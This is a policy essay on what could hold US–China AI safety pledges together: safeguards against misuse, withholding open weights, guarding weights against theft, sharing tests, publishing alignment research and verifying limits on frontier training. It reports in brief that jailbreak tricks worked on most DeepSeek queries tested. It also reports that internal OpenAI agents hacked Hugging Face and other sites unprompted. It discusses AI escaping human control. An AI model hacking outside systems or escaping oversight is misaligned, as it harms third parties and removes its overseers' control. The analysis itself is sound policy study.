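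A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run and alter the model. Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which makes the models *open-weight*.

### Keeping dangerous models from non-state actors

Joe Biden's former national security adviser, Sullivan (2026), argues in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that terrorists could threaten both countries by using AI to paralyse infrastructure or design new bioweapons. A pathogen released in one country would soon reach the other. The protocol that Bessent announced in May therefore addresses a danger the two governments share.

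Companies that add safeguards lose sales and block some honest researchers. How much a country benefits also depends on whether the other country uses safeguards, since attackers can pick whichever model has the weakest protection. Suppose attacks would lower each country's payoff by 10 if either country's models lacked safeguards, and using safeguards lowers a country's own payoff by 2. If both comply, each gets −2. If only one does, it gets −12 and the other gets −10, and if neither does, both get −10. This is a stag hunt with an assurance threshold of 2/10, so each government should comply if it thinks the other is at least 20% likely to.

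When one country's models are clearly more capable, its restraint helps even if the other does nothing, because it gives people time to prepare before a freely available model can do the same things. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos in April without waiting for a Chinese promise. By July it had shared the model with 150 selected organisations in 15 countries so that they could protect their systems first. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, on 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the US government ordered it to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5, but it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

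Chinese models have had weaker safeguards than American ones. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) cites US government research in which standard tricks for getting round safeguards worked 94% of the time on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and 8% on comparable American models. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the US government has an interest in making Chinese models look bad. But DeepSeek's weights are public, so anyone can repeat the tests on its models.

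China also appears to see the danger. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models in 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. Knight and Singer also describe an official Chinese framework from September 2025, which warns that AI could make it easier to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and that open models make misuse more likely to spread.

If China signed insincerely and left its companies' safeguards weak, American testers would probably notice within days of a model's release. They would be much less likely to notice if Beijing let a favoured hacking group use an unrestricted model against American targets, but Beijing would have to be confident that the group would never attack Chinese targets. If the United States signed insincerely, it might use the pledge as an excuse to deny Chinese banks and hospitals models that could find flaws in their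 systems.

#### Security or competition?

Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) published two principles for discussing AI with the United States. The first was to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). This demand is sensible, though it also suits China. Both countries would be safer with a limit on models that help people make pathogens, whereas a limit on any Chinese model that matched America's best would only protect America's lead.

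The think tank recommends that the two governments start with a narrow definition and widen it later. It admits that either side could always find a way to avoid agreeing on one. A narrow list, such as help with making a pathogen or attacking a power grid, would make that harder than a general phrase like "dangerous AI" would.

Washington had also suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" against AI-directed cyberattacks. But a company pays the whole cost of its safeguards, while most victims of an attack would be outside the company. It may therefore gain by breaking its pledge even when its country would lose.

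### Withholding the weights

A company that rents out a model over the internet can block a dangerous user or repair a safeguard. Once it has published the weights, it can do neither, because users have their own copies and can remove the safeguards.

On 17 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and that Moonshot said its performance approached that of Fable. Within three days Moonshot had run out of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscriptions. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights could spread K3 widely, because other organisations could run it on their own computers. Moonshot published them on 27 July, according to *Moonshot AI opens Kimi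 K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026).

A promise to withhold weights would therefore demand much more of China than of the United States, whose leading companies mostly charge for access and keep their weights private. MacCarthy and Schonander think Washington should not press China for such a promise in the AI talks. Beijing would see the request as a way to hold back Chinese competitors, and the Trump administration encourages American companies to publish open models.

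The dispute over K3 shows how easily security and competition get mixed up. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that an American official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and of *distilling* American models, which means training its own model on their answers. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Both accusations concern how Moonshot built K3, and neither shows that K3 would help a terrorist. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reported that K3 also set off a debate in Silicon Valley about banning Chinese open models. The administration reportedly considered acting against these models, but American technology companies objected. It then exempted Chinese open models from its unpublished framework for the most advanced models. According to the Center for American Progress, they therefore face far fewer restrictions in the United States than American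 models do.

#### A breach that nobody can undo

Quick detection deters less here than in the repeated grid game, because the United States would see a breach the same day but could not recall the released copies. It could only punish China in the hope of preventing the next release, and that would be too late if the model already released were dangerous enough.

A promise to wait would be easier to keep than a promise never to publish. Suppose publishing a model now is worth 10 to China, and publishing it in three months is worth 8. There is a 10% chance that the published model would enable an attack that does China 50 in harm, and three months of testing would reveal whether it could. Publishing now is worth 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5 on average. Waiting, and publishing only if the tests find nothing, is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. China should therefore wait, whatever the United States does.

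If attackers would mostly choose American targets, and an attack would harm China by only 20, publishing now is worth 8 and China would prefer not to wait. An American penalty worth more than 0.8 would make China prefer waiting. A fixed waiting period would also make any breach obvious. Moonshot published K3's weights only ten days after unveiling the model.

Beijing may come to want such a rule. In a speech at the launch of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, Xi praised openness but also said that AI must be "secure and controllable". Some experts took this as a hint that China might restrict open models if they caused security problems. The computer scientist Stephen Casper, in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, also sees a converging interest in overseeing the most advanced open models.

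If China signed insincerely, it could let a company publish a dangerous model and then claim that the model fell below the agreed limit or that the company had acted alone. The second excuse would be weak, because Chinese companies must register and test their models with regulators. If the United States signed insincerely, it could stretch the definition of "dangerous" to cover any Chinese model that was taking customers from American companies. China could recover from this more easily than the United States could recover from Chinese bad faith, because China could start publishing again and would have lost only some sales.

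### Guarding weights against theft

A country protects its own investment when it secures its models' weights, so neither government needs a promise from the other before doing it. Better security in China would also help Americans by keeping dangerous Chinese models from criminals, and better American security would help people in China in the same way.

This can give a country a reason to help its rival with security. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that these devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that earlier US-Soviet contacts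 helped. A lack of such contacts hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, though other circumstances tended to favour it.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest common standards for encrypting model weights and for the hardware that protects them, as well as ways for an outsider to check a company's security without seeing the weights. Each company would keep its own defences secret. They also warn that a rival could hide a backdoor in jointly developed verification tools, so they suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

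Self-interest, however, works against a promise not to steal models. A thief gets a model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to develop, and the owner may never notice because it still has its own copy. Each government does better by stealing whether or not the other steals, so this part of the pledge is a prisoner's dilemma. It is also lopsided, like the 2015 promise on commercial hacking, because American spies have less reason to steal models that Chinese companies publish.

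A ban on stealing weights would not cover distillation, which needs only answers from a model that the public can use. American officials treat distillation as a form of theft and issued a cybersecurity warning about it in September, but China might well call it ordinary competition.

If China signed and kept stealing, the United States would lose little more than it would have without the pledge, as long as American companies spent just as much on security. If the United States signed insincerely, its spies would keep breaking into Chinese laboratories, perhaps mainly to learn what the laboratories were building. That spying would be somewhat useful for other pledges, because without inspectors it is one of the few ways to discover a breach. The governments could try to ban copying while tolerating looking, but a spy who can see the weights can usually copy them. The two governments would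 probably do better to agree on how to guard weights and leave spying out of the agreement.

### Testing models and sharing the tests

A government that doesn't test its country's models won't know what a criminal could do with them, so self-interest supports testing at home. Sharing test methods helps a rival, but giving that help is sometimes in a government's own interest. The exchange of test methods that Bessent expects would cover models "before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because they can't be recalled afterward.

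Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests as a rule of thumb that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. At that ratio, sharing benefits the United States unless a 1% gain in the rival's capability does at least 12.5 times as much harm as a 1% gain in its safety does good. The percentages are only illustrative, and nobody has a common scale for safety and capability. But the rule does not require the rival to give anything in return.

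Some tests would not meet this condition. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers try to get the best possible performance from it, and the techniques they discover can improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction is useful in testing, and it improved performance on so many tasks that developers built it into some products. Someone trying to build a model with a dangerous skill can also use the score on a precise test of that skill to measure progress.

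Knight and Singer would therefore share how to run a test but not the exact methods or what it finds. Scientists sometimes test a model by checking whether its help makes volunteers faster or more accurate at a harmless laboratory task that resembles making a dangerous substance. For such a test, the two countries could discuss laboratory security and which harmless tasks to use, without revealing how experts get the model to help. Keeping the exact questions secret also prevents a developer from training a model on the answers, which would make its score meaningless.

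Bucknall and colleagues think testing methods are harder for rivals to share than research on verification or common procedures, but they do not rule out sharing them. They consider shared software for running tests less sensitive than the tests themselves. Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident would be safer still, and the new alert channel needs one.

#### Who would be testing whom?

CCTV's second principle was that the United States must first prove that any rules bind its own companies, including through outside audits. The Center for American Progress says this has mostly happened. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028. But one state's law does not bind the federal government. The federal framework for these models was still secret in September, so Chinese officials can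 hardly judge whether American companies follow it.

Open weights give the United States an advantage in checking test results. American testers can download K3 and examine it as closely as they like, while Chinese testers can at most send questions to Fable, and in July they could not use Mythos at all. If the two countries exchanged test results, China would therefore have to take more on trust than the United States, at least for released models. Neither side can check the other's results for unreleased models.

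If China signed insincerely, it could accept American methods and hand over old or useless ones in return. The Americans would soon notice, because they could try the Chinese tests on their own models. By Sheehan's rule, the United States would still gain if the methods it shared made Chinese models much safer and only slightly more capable. If the United States signed insincerely, it could use the meetings mainly to find out how advanced Chinese laboratories were. China could protect itself by discussing procedures and withholding results.

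Sheehan does not expect either side to take the other at its word. He thinks experts can often tell in conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, although that does not guarantee they will act on it. He also says the United States should walk away if China offers safety measures only in exchange for chips.

A wider agreement could build on existing cooperation. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, points out that engineers from both countries already draft AI standards in an international committee. It also estimates that only about two dozen organisations in the two countries work at the frontier, so both governments know which ones they would have to supervise.

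### Publishing alignment research

The Center for American Progress wants both governments to commit to publishing research on preventing misalignment and on keeping AI under human control. It argues that the United States might gain by publishing some safety methods even if China published nothing, because Chinese AI would then be less likely to escape control. Chinese companies might also build the methods into open models that people around the world use.

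RAND's claim that better alignment is not a long-term competitive advantage is doubtful. One well-known alignment method trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a case where better safety also improves performance. Customers will pay more for a model that reliably does what they ask. RAND also warns that safety technology is often dual-use, meaning the same technique can serve other purposes.

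Papenhausen's model of the race, again with W = 1 and D = 9, can show how much this matters. Suppose both countries are racing, each with an even chance of winning, and the winner's AI has a 20% chance of escaping control. An American laboratory then discovers a technique that cuts the risk to 15%.

If the United States keeps the technique secret, its expected payoff is −1.55. If it publishes the technique and China adopts it, the payoff rises to −1.35, even though China has given nothing in return. The technique might also help China build more capable AI, in which case publishing would lower America's chance of winning. Publishing is still the better choice as long as that chance stays above about 38%. If the technique cut the risk only from 20% to 19%, the chance would have to stay above about 48%, so even a small boost to Chinese capability would be a reason to keep the technique secret.

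The argument for one-sided publishing depends most on how bad a loss of control would be compared with losing the race. If American leaders thought the two equally bad, they would gain nothing by making Chinese AI safer, and any help publishing gave China in the race would be a pure loss. The argument is therefore strong only for someone who fears human extinction more than a Chinese victory. Safer AI could also weaken both countries' reasons to slow down.

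Publishing also does less for open models than the Center for American Progress hopes. A criminal who downloads an aligned model can retrain it to be harmful. Most users don't want to do that, so alignment built into an open model should still prevent some accidents.

If China signed and kept its best research secret, the United States would be in the position just described and would usually still gain by publishing. If American companies published minor results and held back the important ones, China would be no worse off than without the pledge, unless it mistakenly relied on second-rate methods. Neither side could easily tell what the other was holding back, so a government that published only in return for the other's research would have trouble knowing when to stop. Each should publish what it would gain from publishing even if the other side published nothing.

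Reports of accidents are a good start, because they can describe a danger without explaining how to build a better model. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were using internally had hacked other organisations' sites. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the attack on the AI company Hugging Face the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. The Center for American Progress proposed that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the attack and take questions. Beijing might suspect Washington of exaggerating the danger to slow China down, so a detailed technical record would be more persuasive than a warning.

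## What would hold a limit on frontier AI development together?

A limit on frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models, would need verification unless leaders thought the race so dangerous that they would hold back even if the other side did not. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating could expose military and commercial secrets, so governments will accept them only if they fear an unlimited race more than they fear leaks. Alternatively, the United States could share technology to give China a reason to stay out of the race, or each side could threaten to sabotage the other's projects. Both ideas depend on knowing roughly what the other side is building.

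### Proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of America's leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Their reason was that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

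Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no company could risk slowing down alone. But if each would slow down when the others did, they are in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave two reasons for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that each company admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed. The United States and its allies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

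*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Such quick agreement fits a stag hunt, although agreeing in public commits a company to very little. A law could settle the matter among American companies, but not between governments.

Amodei outlined such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One rule would make companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). The difference between 14 days and 60 roughly measures how much longer Anthropic would wait if its competitors had to wait too. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly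 because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants talks with China but also strict controls on chip exports.

Bessent has been less interested in slowing the country down. In June he called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI and said that China was willing to talk only because America was in the lead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*). A few weeks later, when an interviewer asked him about executives who feared losing control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He described his aim as "safe acceleration" and left responsibility with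 the companies, though he said the government could step in. He seems willing to let a company slow down, but not to ask the whole industry to do so.

Chinese officials have not offered to slow down either. In May, Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry said the two countries should promote both the development and the governance of AI, according to *美财长大放厥词* (2026) on the Chinese news site Guancha. Xi's calls for human control of AI are compatible with building it as fast as possible.

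### What the computing gap does to the bargain

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia.

These are two sites rather than two countries, and the gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Bessent told Axios that some Chinese models were 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones. Chinese companies can learn from American research and from American models'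 answers, which takes far fewer chips than discovering everything themselves.

A six-month lead gives the United States some room to slow down alone. One 90-day wait would use up half of that lead, and two in a year would use up nearly all of it, unless slower American progress also slowed the Chinese companies that learn from it.

A common ceiling would affect the two countries differently. Suppose the United States can put 100 units of computing into its largest training run, China can put in 7, and they agree on a ceiling of 20. The United States would have to cut its largest run by four-fifths, while China would give up nothing until its capacity reached the ceiling, which would take about 14 months if it grew 2.5-fold a year. During those months China would be unable to break the agreement, but the United States could start a run five times the permitted size the next day. At first,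 China would therefore need inspections more than the United States would, though American officials would probably demand inspections of China.

The two governments could instead require equal waits between model generations. That would preserve the American lead, so China would be promising to stay behind. In Fearon's model, such disagreements can delay a deal for years.

The country that is ahead in AI may not want any deal. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a country which expects its lead to become lasting and decisive has no incentive to join even a monitoring scheme, because warning its rival would weaken its advantage. A country that is behind might welcome the same scheme. A monitoring agreement is most plausible when neither side is sure that a lead would last.

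Export controls strengthen the American threat of retaliation by preserving the computing gap, which would let America pull ahead again if China cheated. But they also make a Chinese breach harder to detect, because they push Chinese companies towards Huawei's chips, which American officials would find harder to trace than Nvidia's.

### What inspectors could see

Computing is easier to monitor than most of what goes into an AI model, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity. The table shows how much harder it is to monitor limits on other things.

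| What the limit covers | How the other side could check | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Satellite images and power use | What the chips inside are doing |
| Chips | Sales records and counts on site | Smuggled or undeclared chips |
| Large training runs | Logs from the chips | A run split between many sites |
| Research on algorithms | Interviews and whistleblowers | Most of it |
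| Use of a model inside its company | Evaluators on the premises | Nearly everything, without evaluators |

Daley examines an agreement in which both countries declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. The runs could be any size, but each side would get a warning of what the other was building. Daley considers this weaker than a cap but still useful.

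Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which might take decades. Their draft treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 model, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would have banned that training run.

Satellites would help much less with such a low limit. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in training. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ operations would keep 100,000 chips busy for more than nine months and draw about as much power as a small city. A run of 10²⁴ would need 1,000 chips for 29 days and about 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that governments find the existing chips, gather them into monitored facilities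 and track new ones from the time they are made. Few companies can make advanced chips, so tracking new ones would probably be easier than finding those already sold.

Violations also have to be detected early. As Daley notes, a scheme that detects a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model gives no warning. Because 10,000 chips would finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in three days, monthly inspections would be too slow, and the chips would have to report their activity continuously.

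#### Better algorithms and internal use

A limit on computing gradually stops limiting capability. If better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given capability to a third each year, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model as good as R1 after about 15 months. Some models can also gain abilities without new training by using more computing for each answer.

For this reason, Scher and colleagues would ban both large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence. To detect banned research, inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. The research ban is probably the weakest part of their treaty, because a few people with a new idea are much harder to find than a thousand chips, and a researcher in China would take a serious risk by reporting a state project to foreigners.

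Amodei's waiting period would be hard to check from outside too. A data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to helping design the next model within a day, and neither satellite images nor a chip count would show the change. He considers evaluators inside the companies essential for verifying any pledge to slow down. They could enforce an American law, but an agreement with China would require Beijing to admit foreign evaluators or Washington to trust Chinese ones.

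### When inspections reveal too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that rivals keep paying for arms races instead of agreeing to avoid them because an inspection thorough enough to show whether a country is complying may also reveal the country's vulnerabilities to an enemy. They found this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

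The problem with inspection is worst where forbidden and permitted work happen in the same place. Daley cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A data centre is as visible as a silo, but it may run a chatbot and do work for a laboratory and an intelligence agency on the same day. Inspectors who looked closely enough to find a forbidden training run could also learn how fast the inspected country could mobilise its chips in a crisis and how its best company trains models.

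The payoffs from the grid pledge (T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1) show how this can prevent an agreement. Suppose leaked secrets lower a government's payoff for as long as inspections continue, and a government that inspectors catch cheating ends up in a race and gets P.

| Inspection | Chance of catching a secret run | Loss from leaks | Payoff from complying | Payoff from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
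| Counting chips | 40% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Logs with the secrets removed | 70% | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Full access | 90% | 3 | 0 | 1.1 |

If inspectors only count chips, each government does better by cheating. If inspectors have full access, complying is worth 0 to each government, less than the 1 it would get from a race, so neither would sign. Both would sign and comply only if inspectors had a level of access between these two, and even then the margin is narrow.

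Better technology does not necessarily help, because AI that searches the logs for forbidden runs can also find secrets in them. An inspector might also keep the logs until better AI could extract more. If improved tools raised the chance of catching a secret run to 80% but also raised the loss from leaks to 2.1, complying would be worth only 0.9 and the agreement would fail. Daley expects a vicious circle in which governments that fear spying restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access.

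Inspections would also show each side how far ahead or behind it was. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a large advantage. If inspectors revealed that the two countries were almost level in such a race, both might hurry, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

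#### Two ways to live with the leaks

Daley's solution is what he calls *filterability*, separating the evidence of compliance from everything else. A chip might prove that it was not used in a large training run without revealing what it was used for. The inspected side could also check what the inspectors had collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a government's intelligence service.

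He also wants the two countries to test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, and its methods later became part of the treaty banning all nuclear tests. But that work took two decades, and AI is changing much too fast to wait that long.

Politicians have to decide how much doubt to accept, however good verification methods become. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The two sides settled that year for a treaty that left out underground tests.

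Scher and colleagues accept that inspections might leak sensitive information and that their treaty would end America's lead. They think a race would be far worse, because many experts see roughly a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. In the table, this would make P much lower. If P were −5 instead of 1, complying with full access would still be worth 0, but a race would be worth −5, so both governments would sign. Counting chips would then be enough to deter cheating, because complying would be worth 2.5 and cheating 0.7. Leaders who feared a race that much would tolerate more intrusive inspections, although they would need them less. Scher and colleagues still want strict inspections, since a single undetected breach might cause the disaster.

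### Sharing technology with the side that is behind

The United States could offer China something in return for staying out of the race. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a working paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a race between a leader and a laggard. The laggard agrees not to pursue the most powerful technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is a similar bargain, in which countries without the weapons agree not to build them in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology.

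Payments would be simpler, but they may not work. Suppose China is a year behind, and the United States pays it every year to stop developing frontier AI. The American lead grows until China can no longer catch up, and then the United States has no reason to keep paying. China can foresee this, so it would resume racing while it still had a chance. The United States can foresee that too, so the deal would never begin. Paying everything up front is no better, because China could take the money and race.

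Sharing technology works differently from paying money because it keeps the lagging country able to compete. If the United States passes on an older discovery whenever it makes a new one, China stays about a year behind. China can resume racing at any time with as good a chance as it had at the beginning, and that threat gives the United States a reason to keep sharing. Letting China use American models over the internet would probably fail, as money would, because China would learn too little to stay close behind.

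#### Neither too close nor too far

Stafford and Trager found that when winning is very valuable, such a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. For example, suppose winning is worth 10 to either country and losing is worth 0. Sharing the technology raises China's payoff by 2 and lowers America's by 2. If China races, its research lowers its own payoff by 1, and its accidents lower America's by 1. Let p be China's chance of winning a race.

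Let p be China's chance of winning the race. China gets 2 from the deal and 10p − 1 from racing, so it accepts the deal if p is at most 30%. The United States gets 8 from the deal and 10(1 − p) − 1 from racing, so it offers the deal if p is at least 10%. A deal is therefore possible only when p is between 10% and 30%. If China is closer than that, it would rather try to win, and if it is further behind, the United States has no need to share.

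The bargain can hold even if both sides monitor each other imperfectly. Suppose the bargain is worth 2 to China, while an open race, which it has a 20% chance of winning, is worth 1. A project small enough to hide might add a 5% chance of winning, worth 0.5, and cost 0.3 to run, for a net gain of 0.2. If the United States detected the project and stopped sharing technology, China would get 1 instead of 2. The project is therefore not worthwhile if the chance of detection is above 20%. China cannot see every American discovery, but it can see whether the next package of technology arrives on schedule. It would find it harder to tell whether the package contained anything important.

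#### Would it work for superintelligence?

This bargain leaves a large gap as a limit on AI, because only the laggard, China, would stop. The United States could still build superintelligence alone. It might proceed more carefully without a rival close behind, but the deal would not require it to. China would also have to accept losing the race, and it could not expect the United States to keep sharing technology after winning. If Chinese leaders thought defeat would be permanent, a few years of useful technology would do little to make up for it.

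China also gets some American know-how without a deal. If that halved the value of what the United States could offer, China would accept a deal only when its chance of winning was 20% or less, rather than 30% or less.

Shared technology can also help a country cheat. India tested a nuclear bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. American officials who keep advanced chips from China are unlikely to share the methods for using them, so a bargain based on sharing technology is probably more realistic for medical or industrial AI than for general-purpose models.

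### Threats of sabotage

Katzke and Futerman warned that a country might attack a rival's AI project before the project succeeded. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this threat could keep both sides from racing. A country might use a cyberattack to corrupt a rival's training run or, if that failed, physically attack its data centres. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the great powers' position. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments explain which actions would provoke which response and build data centres far from cities.

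Sabotage lowers T, the payoff for racing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that successful sabotage would cut this payoff from 5 to 1. A country would then hold back if it thought sabotage was at least 50% likely to succeed. Neither country would have to sign an agreement or admit inspectors.

The threat has to be believable, and that depends on how well each side can see the other's progress. Suppose an attack on a data centre would carry a 10% chance of a war five times as bad as losing the race. The expected harm from attacking is then half the harm of losing, so an attack makes sense only against a project that is at least 50% likely to bring defeat. Satellite pictures of a data centre cannot show how likely that is. If AI began to improve itself rapidly on chips already in use, there might be no change visible from outside. A government could wait too long or attack a project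 that was never going to succeed.

Sabotage could also escalate. A cyberattack that ruins a training run might cause no deaths, but the victim could repair the damage and retaliate with a cyberattack of its own. Bombing a data centre in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia would be an act of war between nuclear powers. A government that knew its rival was prepared to attack would be more likely to mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage.

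These threats would make the pledges discussed earlier harder to keep. Secret access to the rival's electricity grid would be one of the most useful preparations for sabotage, so both sides would have more reason to search for flaws in each other's grids. They would also want to scatter and hide their chips, while inspectors would want to know where every large group of chips was. A rival could use a complete list of data centres to choose targets. Fear of attack could instead lead a side to accept inspections if they were the best way to convince its rival that there was nothing to attack, but that side would first have to trust the rival with the list.

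### The sceptics' case

Sceptics who think no limit on AI is verifiable are probably right about algorithms and the internal use of models, at least until both countries admit evaluators, but they are less convincing about very large training runs. Monitoring only has to detect breaches big enough to change who is ahead, and Washington accepted some undetected cheating when it asked for seven inspections a year instead of hundreds. As algorithms improve, however, fewer dangerous runs will be easy for outsiders to see. Scher and colleagues warn that better algorithms and the spread of chips could eventually make monitoring unworkable, which they consider a reason to reach an agreement soon.

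The other common objection is that China would gain by slowing its rivals down. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, found little new in the AI governance plan that China announced in July 2025 and thought its purpose might lie in the international organisation that came with it. A country that is behind does benefit when the leader stops, and it might sign an agreement only to catch up.

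The longer the commitment, the more harm an insincere signatory would do. If the United States agreed to wait 90 days before using each new model to build the next, and China secretly did not wait, the United States would lose about three months of its lead before it could decide whether to wait again. A promise to stop for five years would be far riskier. The governments could therefore begin with short waits and extend them only if each was satisfied with the other's behaviour. Scher and colleagues likewise propose introducing their treaty in stages.

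Chinese officials could make the same objection. Amodei says pacing would not sacrifice America's lead, and he wants to keep advanced chips out of China while both countries slow down. To Chinese officials, this could easily look like an attempt to make a temporary lead permanent. China would find it easier to accept a slowdown if the agreement relaxed some chip controls in stages, but the United States would then lose part of the advantage that makes slowing down safe for it.

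Even a sincere agreement between the two countries would not last unless other countries joined. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. They expect the two countries to bring in most other governments by offering access to AI for permitted uses and, where necessary, imposing sanctions. Both would have a strong interest in doing so, because neither would want to stop only to see a third country take the lead.

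## If a pledge enforces itself, what does signing it add?

Signing helps most in a stag hunt, where each government would keep the pledge if it were confident enough that the other would too. It adds little to a pledge that both would keep anyway, except some protection in case their interests change. Sceptics argue that governments mostly sign pledges to do what they already intend to do.

### Orchestras that play easy music

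In the early 1990s, several scholars found that states usually keep their treaties, even though hardly anyone enforces them. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) attributed breaches more to vague wording, lack of capacity and changed circumstances than to deliberate cheating.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was high but doubted that it meant much. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras that rehearse less may choose easier music, and governments may likewise choose treaties that are easy to keep.

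Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's *depth of cooperation*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties are more tempting to break, so they need stronger threats. In their model, two countries each start with a 100% tariff. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if a breach would bring two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

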